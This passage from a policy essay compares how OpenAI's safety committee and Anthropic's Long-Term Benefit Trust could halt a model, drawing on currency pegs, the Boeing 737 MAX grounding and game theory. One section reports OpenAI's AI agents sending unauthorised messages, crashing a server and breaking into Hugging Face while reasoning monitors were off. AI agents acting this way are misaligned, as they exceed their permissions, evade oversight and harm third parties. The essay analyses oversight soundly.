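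But the company's board decides which directors are independent. Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. These ties don't show that any director has put business first, but they do mean that a halt on release could hurt the company that pays a director's salary, and a day of training each year won't change that.

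### A committee with no known staff

The SSC's members are all part-time, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees that was running large numbers of AI agents at once by the summer of 2026. Such a committee needs people who can read test results, question engineers and notice what is missing from a presentation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had anyone assigned to this work. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money and run its operations, and it had no chief executive.

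The memorandum obliges OpenAI to provide the nonprofit with staff, services and access to its models and research, free of charge, where the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore give the committee a dozen engineers of its own. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with this promise, but the agreement that sets out the details isn't public, so the company may be providing help that outsiders can't see.

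Borrowed staff would have divided loyalties too. An engineer on loan to the committee for six months has a reason to be lenient if they expect to return to the team whose model is under review. Staff hired directly by the nonprofit would have less reason to be lenient.

Christiano's appointment in September gave the committee technical expertise but no known staff. It also appears to satisfy OpenAI's promise that, by late October 2026, a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Not For Private Gain treats a new appointment as enough.

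### What did the committee know about Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best public test of whether warnings reach the committee. OpenAI's employees had several chances to raise the alarm beforehand, beginning with the agents' unauthorised messages in May and the decision of 27 June to let a test continue. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyberattack tests three days later. The monitors that check models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

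When Not For Private Gain reported in September, OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. The campaign has asked the company how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response.

The memorandum does not guarantee that the committee would have known about the danger before the news reported it. It lets the chair attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information the board receives, but managers needn't tell the chair anything they don't tell the board. An engineer's decision to keep a test running rarely reaches a board of directors, so the committee could have received all the information it was entitled to without learning of the danger.

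Even a well-informed committee might not have had the power to act. The danger arose while OpenAI was training and testing models, before it released anything, so the committee's explicit power to halt a release did not apply. The committee would have had to rely on its approval right and on the broad reading of "development". Managers might well have agreed to stop if asked, but the committee could not have been sure of prevailing if anyone had challenged its authority.

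A board committee at OpenAI can't approve every test, and trying to would slow the company badly. It would be better to list the events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as an agent leaving its test environment, but no such list is public.

After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain supports this decision. The arrangement is slightly awkward, though, because one of the things to investigate is what the committee itself knew. METR and the research group Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour, but not the company's oversight.

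### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic set up the LTBT in 2023 as a separate body whose main power is to elect and remove some of the company's directors. It holds this power through a special share, called Class T, which has no claim on profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the arrangement as an attempt to "fine-tune" corporate governance for the challenges of advanced AI, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the outcome. The trust's portion of the board was to grow over time to a majority, and it is now four of the seven seats.

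*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rules for trustees in the final prospectus for Anthropic's share listing in November 2026. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. They have to tell the board's nominating committee before they make an appointment, but they don't need its agreement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, so management at least gets a chance to object.

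A one-year term would score poorly on an index of central bank independence. But the other trustees make the appointments, so the company can't simply wait for a strict trustee's term to end and then appoint someone more lenient. A trustee who displeases the company is therefore fairly safe, but may be gone within a year after displeasing three colleagues. By late October 2026 the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Cuéllar, who was a trustee when Bernanke joined, was no longer a trustee.

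### From a worried trustee to a halted model

Anthropic's trust cannot order a halt to training, internal use or release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

If the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can advise the board against it. If the directors they elected disagree, the trustees can replace them. The new directors then have to learn the facts, win a vote and instruct the chief executive to stop. This might take weeks, and many models launch sooner than that after the decision to release them. Threatening to remove directors could work faster, but it is a drastic response to a disagreement over one model, and trustees who did it often would soon struggle to find good directors.

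The trust also has a majority only if it fills all four of its seats, and in October 2026 it had filled three. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that one trust-elected director had resigned in May and that the trust had not yet replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the outcome if the board had split along these lines over a release. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so whoever can withhold that approval could keep the trust at three.

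Anthropic's directors also have looser duties than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, states that they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows them to halt a profitable model, but also to count the lost profit as a reason not to, even when the issue is safety.

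Some accounts make the trust sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. That is true of some decisions about the trust's own position. Before the listing, for example, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this was meant to let it act through its directors.

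The trust has its most direct say over a model when a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models, because the trust must then approve the report. The board can amend the policy that requires this approval.

Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, does not mention the committee having any power to stop a release. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops infers that it elected Liddell too. The committee may be the quickest way for the trustees' worries to reach management, because no one has to be dismissed first.

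### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

Under the trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain these rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They expected most changes to come from the trustees and the company acting together, but the trust was an experiment, and the company wanted a way out if it went wrong.

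The company had good reason to include this provision, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and nobody could otherwise correct them.

Critics object that investors could use the same provision to remove a trust that was doing its job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which first appeared on the website AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The title goes further than the evidence, because a supermajority is hard to assemble and a trust that is hard to remove still has some power. But Anthropic had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how hard removal would be.

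Shortly before the listing, public documents still did not show whether stockholders could override the trust. loops read the charter as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026 and found no provision for an override. Any such provision had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate, unpublished voting agreement might have limited whom the trust could elect.

### Founders, employees and the trust after the listing

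Anthropic's listing protected the trust from investors but left it more exposed to the founders. The company issued a single Class F share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary stockholders hold the other 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, have no vote on general matters.

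Investors therefore cannot lift a halt on release by voting, but they may have other means. Several suppliers have promised Anthropic financing that depends on delivery milestones, and the company owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from 30 September 2026. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But losing a major product would quickly hurt a company with bills that large.

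The founders are a more serious rival to the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule it if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which, according to the preliminary prospectus, can vote "only on certain limited matters". In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. If the founders and the trust disagreed about appointing or removing a director, such a vote could decide the outcome.

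Giving employees that role is better for the trust than letting the founders overrule it alone. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI and might well side with the trustees. But they also own shares, work for the founders every day and have probably never met a trustee. OpenAI's employees chose their chief executive over their board in 2023 by a huge margin. The trustees would need to explain themselves to the staff early and clearly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

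If the old supermajority provision survived the listing and counts general votes, the founders can now block any supermajority with their 50.1 per cent. With their support, a two-thirds threshold would require only a third of the remaining votes. KSL reports that the October filing also provides for a future in which the Class T share no longer exists, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". So Anthropic evidently thinks the trust could lose its power, even though the share has no expiry date.

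Anthropic defends the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record gives this some support, since they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and the company has halted work several times while they ran it. But in the most likely dispute over a halt, the trust would want to stop a model and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would want to continue. Amodei is also a director and one of the seven founders, so the arrangement gives his side extra votes.

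Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public stockholders. A serious argument over safety might divide the founders in this way, which would give the decision on general matters to the investors whom the structure otherwise keeps out.

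The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support that description, since none of them is known mainly for work on AI alignment. Between them, they have run a global health charity, a national security think tank and the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs advises the government on security.

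### The two bodies compared

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Power over a model | Can halt a release; power over training and internal use is unclear | Cannot halt anything; elects four of the seven directors, who can |
| Overriding the decision | The nonprofit's full board, probably | The founders, if employees support them |
| Replacing the people | The nonprofit's board, with no published limits | The other trustees, once a year |
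| Rewriting the rules | The nonprofit must notify California, which has no veto | Depends on a trust agreement that was unpublished in October 2026 |
| Going around the body | Managers can leave the company's board, and so the chair, uninformed | Managers can act before the trust has time to change the board |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance profit, affected people and the public purpose |

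OpenAI's SSC would be more useful than Anthropic's LTBT for stopping an imminent release, because it could refuse to allow it. The LTBT would probably last longer if a chief executive spent two years replacing cautious people with compliant ones, since its members choose one another. Anthropic could give its board's safety committee the SSC's power over releases and let only directors appointed by the trust sit on it. OpenAI could let the SSC's members choose their own successors. Neither change would require a new kind of institution, but both would take power from people who now have it.

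Publishing the existing documents would be easier. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for the resolution and the contract that define the SSC's powers, and loops has asked Anthropic for the trust agreement and the voting agreement. The companies may have commercial reasons to keep some clauses private, but those reasons hardly apply to the rules for stopping a model. Until OpenAI publishes the contract, a manager there who is planning a risky training run and the committee members' own colleagues can only guess whether the committee could stop the run.

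## Can a halt survive investors and rivals who keep going?

Charters and voting rules determine who may lift a halt, but they don't change how much the company loses during one. Investors, suppliers and rivals can keep increasing that loss even if they have no vote. Central banks have faced similar pressure when defending a currency peg, a promise to hold a currency at a fixed exchange rate with another, because anyone with money can bet that the government will give up.

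### How belief can break a peg

A central bank defends a peg by buying its own currency with its foreign reserves, and by raising interest rates so that people earn more from holding the currency. Reserves can run out, and high rates hurt borrowers. In the mid-1990s the economist Maurice Obstfeld explained why a government that could afford to defend its peg might still abandon it:

1. The government compares the loss from defending the peg with the loss from giving it up. Giving it up includes a fixed loss, such as political humiliation and broken trust.
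2. If people expect a devaluation (a cut in the currency's official value), lenders demand higher interest and workers demand higher pay. Defending the peg then hurts the economy more.
3. Once the loss from defending exceeds the loss from giving up, the government devalues, and the people who expected this turn out to be right.

The numbers from the inflation model also work here if inflation now stands for the fall in the currency. When people trust the peg, the government loses 8 by keeping it and 5.33 by leaving it, a gain of 2.67 from leaving. When people expect a devaluation, it loses 18 by keeping the peg and 12 by leaving it, a gain of 6. Suppose breaking the promise also carries a fixed loss of 4. The government then keeps a trusted peg, because 4 is more than 2.67, and abandons a distrusted one, because 4 is less than 6. Only people's beliefs differ between the two cases. A fixed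 loss above 6 would protect the peg whatever people believed, and one below 2.67 would never protect it.

Obstfeld also showed why traders watch one another. Suppose a central bank has reserves of 10, and two traders can each sell it up to 6 of its currency. A trader who sells alone can't exhaust the reserves and loses 1 in trading costs. If both sell, the peg breaks and each makes 1.5, so each sells only if the other seems likely to. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023. One engineer's resignation would have changed little, but the open letter showed every employee that hundreds of others were ready to leave.

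### Britain on 16 September 1992

In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members kept their currencies within agreed bands. The pound had to stay above about 2.78 German marks. Germany kept interest rates high after reunification, so Britain had to keep its own rates high even though it was in recession. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so every increase soon raised homeowners' payments.

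On the morning of 16 September 1992, Britain's main interest rate was 10 per cent and traders were selling pounds in huge quantities. The government raised the rate to 12 per cent at 11 o'clock, and early in the afternoon it announced a rise to 15 per cent for the next day, but the pound stayed at its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. That evening Norman Lamont, the chancellor, announced that Britain was suspending its membership of the mechanism. The 15 per cent rate never took effect, and the next day the rate was back at 10 per cent.

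An interest rate of 15 per cent a year pays about 0.3 per cent a week. Traders who saw a one-in-ten chance of the pound falling by 10 per cent that week expected to lose 1 per cent by holding it. Offsetting that loss would have taken an annual rate above 50 per cent. Sweden raised its overnight rate to 500 per cent on the same day and kept its peg until November. Britain's two increases were too small to stop the selling, and they caused enough pain to convince traders that the government couldn't keep them up.

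Economists still disagree about how much belief mattered, since the recession had already made the peg unattractive. Leaving turned out better than ministers had feared. By January 1993 the interest rate was down to 6 per cent and the economy was recovering. The loss from giving up was real but bearable, and traders may have estimated it more accurately than the government did.

When a safety body orders a halt, it should choose one that the company can bear for as long as the work might take. A drastic halt that everyone expects to last two days will only encourage people to wait it out.

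### Argentina's convertibility law

Argentina tried to make its peg harder to abandon by putting it in a statute. The convertibility law of 1991 fixed the exchange rate, at one peso to the dollar from 1992, and required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves. Inflation fell from more than 2,000 per cent in 1990 to below 5 per cent by 1994. The peg survived a banking crisis in 1995, after Mexico's devaluation frightened investors across Latin America.

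Many households and firms relied on the law and borrowed in dollars although they earned pesos, so a devaluation would have ruined them. This made the promise more believable, because breaking it would hurt much of the country. But a long recession began in 1998, Brazil devalued its currency in 1999, and Argentina couldn't follow without breaking its own law. In 2001 depositors began to withdraw their savings. Congress passed a law that year declaring bank deposits untouchable, and in December the government froze them. The president resigned after deadly riots, the country defaulted on its debt, and in January 2002 Congress ended the fixed rate over a single weekend. By mid-year the peso had lost more than two-thirds of its value, and the economy shrank by about 11 per cent in 2002.

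The statute probably helped the peg last longer than an ordinary promise would have, but it also made the eventual collapse worse. The statute increased the loss from abandoning the peg but did not limit the loss from keeping it, which grew until it was the greater of the two. A halt written into a company's charter could fail in the same way if the charter made no provision for changed circumstances.

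### Bills that fall due during a halt

Argentina's dollar debts gave people a reason to defend the promise. AI companies' contracts give them a reason to resist a halt, because the contracts assume that new models will keep bringing in more money. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. Most of the longer-term spending will come after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half of this falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

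Anthropic has some room to cut back. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about 24 per cent of that total, depends on contractual conditions or carries termination rights. But KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* reports that an earlier version of the plan, with six partners, rested mostly on contracts Anthropic could not cancel.

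Anthropic owes this money whether it halts or not, so these bills are not part of the loss from a halt, but they leave less room for lost revenue. The $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026 comes to about $1.4 billion a week, so more than $8 billion would fall due during an average six-week halt. A company with few fixed bills could absorb a bad quarter by spending less, but one with large fixed bills might have to borrow on poor terms, sell shares at a low price or miss a payment, each of which adds to the loss from the halt.

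A company has the most trouble paying its bills when it withdraws a model that customers already use, because it loses the revenue from that model. If it only halts training, it can still use the idle chips to serve customers or run safety tests.

Employees paid in shares have the same financial interest as investors. An engineer with $3 million in unsold shares loses $300,000 if a halt cuts the share price by 10 per cent, which could be more than a year's salary. OpenAI's employees had a similar motive in 2023, when a share sale depended on Altman's return. The motive is likely to be strongest just after a company goes public, because employees usually have to wait months before they can sell.

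Investors don't always punish a halt, though. Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed its next model in November, perhaps because investors expected the delay to be short or feared an accident more than a delay. A company can also reduce pressure from investors by staying private. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI's private investors still want a return, but the company has no public share price that could fall after a halt.

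### When a rival launches

In the constructed example, halting an unprotected model causes a loss of 10, and releasing it causes an expected harm of 6. Suppose a rival launches a comparable model two weeks into the halt, customers begin to switch, and the loss from halting rises to 15. A committee member who counts the harm double, as 12, supported the halt when the loss was 10 but favors release at 15.

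A penalty for lifting the halt early works like the fixed loss in Obstfeld's model. For a body that counts the harm at its actual size, the penalty must exceed 4 to protect the halt before the rival's launch and 9 to protect it afterwards. The rival's model may also reduce what the halt achieves. If half of the harm would now happen anyway, the halt prevents a harm of only 3, and the penalty must exceed 12.

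The prospect of a rival's launch can also weaken the threat of a halt, making a development team less willing to pay for safeguards. Suppose the member who counts the harm double has the deciding vote. A team that would bear the whole loss of 10 from a halt will still pay 2 for safeguards unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that a rival will launch in time to prevent the halt. If the team would bear only 3 of that loss, it will skip the safeguards once it puts the chance of such a launch above one in three.

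Unlike currency traders who bet against a peg, who profit only if it breaks, a rival gains customers for as long as the halt lasts. The rival therefore has no reason to campaign against the halt, but it adds to the pressure to reverse it just by carrying on with its business.

A credible halt can both help and hurt an AI company. The development team works harder on the safeguards if it believes the halt will hold, but customers who believe this sign with a rival sooner. Publishing an estimate of the time needed might keep some of those customers, provided the company doesn't treat the estimate as a deadline.

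### What the leaders said in September 2026

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised his position as that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone and needed international coordination. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a growing belief among AI executives and researchers that they could not safely slow the race on their own. Meanwhile OpenAI was speeding up its own research. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did.

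On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. The second required companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third required coordination with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Within nine hours, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had endorsed the plan's general direction.

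In these statements, the leaders claimed that one company's restraint would not slow the whole field enough. They didn't quite claim that a company is unable to stop. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told the council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

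David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate. Others opposed any slowdown. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, advising the industry to "run as fast as you can". Huang would lose money from a slowdown because Nvidia sells AI chips.

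### Does a lone halt only hand over the lead?

The argument against halting alone is that a less careful company will build the dangerous model anyway, a little later. Meanwhile, the company that halted loses its customers, its best researchers and its influence over the rules. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it removed its commitment to pause. Staff can sincerely believe the argument. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel "their companies are trapped in a race", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

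A company that is three months ahead, however, can hold back a release for six weeks and still launch first. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, and says that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. A lead, like a central bank's reserves, protects a commitment only until it runs out. Rivals and staff can estimate when that will be, and they will expect the company to lift the halt at about that time. A lead of a few months is therefore enough for a known repair, but perhaps not for an alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

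The company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down together and keeps their current positions. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. That is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the company in the lead is also best placed to slow down first.

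Another reply is that a short halt sacrifices little. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If so, such a halt can't lose much of a lead over other countries, though it may still matter between companies. But it also can't make the world much safer, apart from whatever the company repairs in that time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but no company has offered to stop for that long by itself. The reply therefore works for the halts that have happened so far, but much less well for the longer ones that might matter most.

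A visible halt may also persuade others to follow. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but some independent evidence supports it. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer on outside evaluators the same day it appeared, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from later that month, advocated similar steps. But a company gives up much less by accepting outside evaluators than by halting. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell short, most other companies made weaker promises or none, and Anthropic eventually gave up its own.

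### Halting if others do

A company that fears being left behind can make a conditional commitment, a promise to halt if its rivals do. In the constructed example, two companies each have an unprotected model. If both halt, each loses only 5 because customers have no better alternative. If one halts alone, it loses 15. Each released model causes an expected harm of 6. The table shows the loss as a safety body would count it and as managers would if they gave the harm half as much weight.

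| What happens | Loss to the safety body | Loss to the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies halt | 5 | 5 |
| Only this company releases | 6 | 3 |
| Both companies release | 12 | 6 |
| Only the rival releases | 21 | 18 |

The safety body wants to halt if the rival halts, because 5 is less than 6, and to release if the rival releases, because 12 is less than 21. It needs only assurance that the rival will halt, so a conditional commitment suits it well. The managers want to release whatever the rival does, even though they too would prefer a joint halt to a joint release. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by breaking an agreement that would benefit both. So rivals can reach a joint halt more easily if their safety bodies decide than if their managers do.

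In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Cooperation can survive in such games if the players are patient, meet repeatedly with no known end, and can see what the others do. Dasdan doubts that AI developers meet these conditions. But he also notes that the temptation to cheat grows with the number of players, so a small group may find it easier to cooperate. On 12 September, the heads of four leading laboratories agreed on a direction in one day. Work in game theory has also shown that players can sometimes cooperate when they see each other's actions only imperfectly.

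An agreement to halt is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. Suppose managers agree to halt every unprotected model, and the agreement ends for good once cheating is discovered. If that happens before the next model, a company that cheats reduces its loss from 5 to 3 on the current model but increases it from 5 to 6 on every later one. Managers then keep the agreement if they give each model at least 67 per cent as much weight as the one before. If the cheating stays hidden for one more model, the minimum rises to 82 per cent. A company that thinks the next model will put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about later models.

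Rivals would have to be able to verify several things for a conditional halt to work:

- The other company has stopped the activity in question. For training and internal use, this takes inspectors or records of how the company uses its chips.
- Both companies apply the same test for starting the halt, so that neither can exempt its own model.
- Both apply the same conditions for ending it.

If each company promises to halt only after the other has, both can keep their promises without ever halting. The companies need a shared trigger, such as a date or a test result.

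Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide much of this information, because they would examine training as well as finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November. ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and Open AI want a global AI watchdog* (2026) describes other suggestions, including limits on the size of training runs and inspections that protect commercial secrets. In it, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can also violate competition law, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support.

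Agreements that include China would be harder still. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and considers a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the hardest measures to agree on. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. But satellite images can show a missile silo more easily than they can show what a data centre is computing. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating those treaties.

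### How to prove restraint

Research on relations between states offers some ways to make such promises believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their main tool is the costly signal, an action involving losses that someone insincere would not accept. A government can, for instance, make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken, or accept losses up front or in instalments. A stronger option is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible.

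Companies could adapt some of these. Two rivals might each leave a large deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they resumed training early. Paying for resident inspectors would be a cost in instalments. A company could also lease out its training chips for the length of the halt. This would come close to a foreclosure guarantee as long as the company couldn't easily rent others.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect companies as well. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to someone who is about to gain enormous power. In the constructed example, a deposit of 5 would stop an ordinary body from lifting a halt when the loss was 10 but not when it was 15, and the gain from a dominant model could be far greater than either. Second, intentions can change. Others can learn from a signal about the people in charge now, but a new chief executive or president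 may want something different.

They are more hopeful when an adversary doubts that the United States will gain overwhelming power, because it then needs less reassurance, and may need it only until the situation changes. That favours short joint halts that the companies can renew. A rival that agrees to stop for six weeks has to trust the inspectors and the other company's leaders only for that long, and by the end it will have seen whether they kept their word.

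## Would a government regulator hold a halt better than a company body?

Rival companies may struggle to agree on a joint halt, but a government can order them all to stop. In the two-company example, halting both models makes each company lose 5, for a total of 10, and prevents an expected harm of 12. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would therefore still want the halt on test day, even if it had no reputation to protect and no unusually strict official in charge. But it can bind only the companies in its jurisdiction. If a foreign rival kept selling and took enough customers to push each company's loss above 6, the companies' combined loss would exceed the harm prevented, and the regulator would prefer to let both models go ahead.

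Governments have little experience halting AI development, but they have long had the power to ground aircraft, cut off research funding and close banks.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, warned pilots about the problem but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without the fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

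A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model within a day and European regulators within two. On 12 March Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to vouch for the MAX, and the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day, when new satellite data suggested that the two planes that crashed had followed similar paths.

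The FAA was late to ground the MAX, but then kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing kept predicting approval before the end of 2019. That December Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, told Muilenburg that this timetable was unrealistic and complained that Boeing's public statements gave the impression that the company was trying to rush the agency. Within two weeks Boeing had announced that it would suspend MAX production and had fired Muilenburg. The FAA cleared the plane on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software and the agency had approved new pilot training. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

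Two circumstances made it easier for the FAA to keep the MAX grounded. The pandemic emptied airports from March 2020, so airlines were in less of a hurry for new planes. Foreign regulators had also stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the MAX's safety and were doing their own reviews. If Boeing had pushed the FAA into an early approval, the plane would still have been grounded in Europe, which waited until January 2021, and in China, where airlines resumed flights only in January 2023.

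Even when a regulator holds firm, legislators can change the rules, as Congress did for Boeing. A 2020 law required modern cockpit alerts on any airliner that the FAA certified after December 2022. Boeing could not get two new versions of the MAX certified in time and asked for relief. In December 2022, Congress removed the deadline in return for some added safety features.

The FAA intervened again after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. It grounded 171 planes for inspection. When it released them later that month, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. The cap lasted almost 21 months, through a change of president and the departure of the administrator who had imposed it. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting Boeing's production lines. The cap was a weaker test of the FAA than its length suggests, because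 quality problems and a long strike kept Boeing below 38 a month until about the middle of 2025.

### The pause on dangerous virus research

In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. On 17 October the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists already funded to do this work to stop voluntarily.

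The pause affected 21 projects. Virologists objected that it also covered work on vaccines and outbreak tracking. But a funding agency could exempt research it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health exempted 10 projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. These exemptions removed some of the best arguments against the pause, while the other 11 projects had to wait.

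The White House had announced at the start that the pause would last until the government adopted a policy for judging such experiments. An advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and in January 2017 the White House published guidance that told agencies what they had to do before funding could resume. The pause ended on the terms set at the start on 19 December 2017, when the health department created a panel to review the riskiest proposals before it funded them. But the panel was a weak safeguard, because it reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years and approved two influenza studies without announcing the approvals.

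The government could easily enforce the pause because it funded the work. It had no such leverage over privately funded laboratories, and it would have none over AI companies funded by investors.

### Credit Suisse

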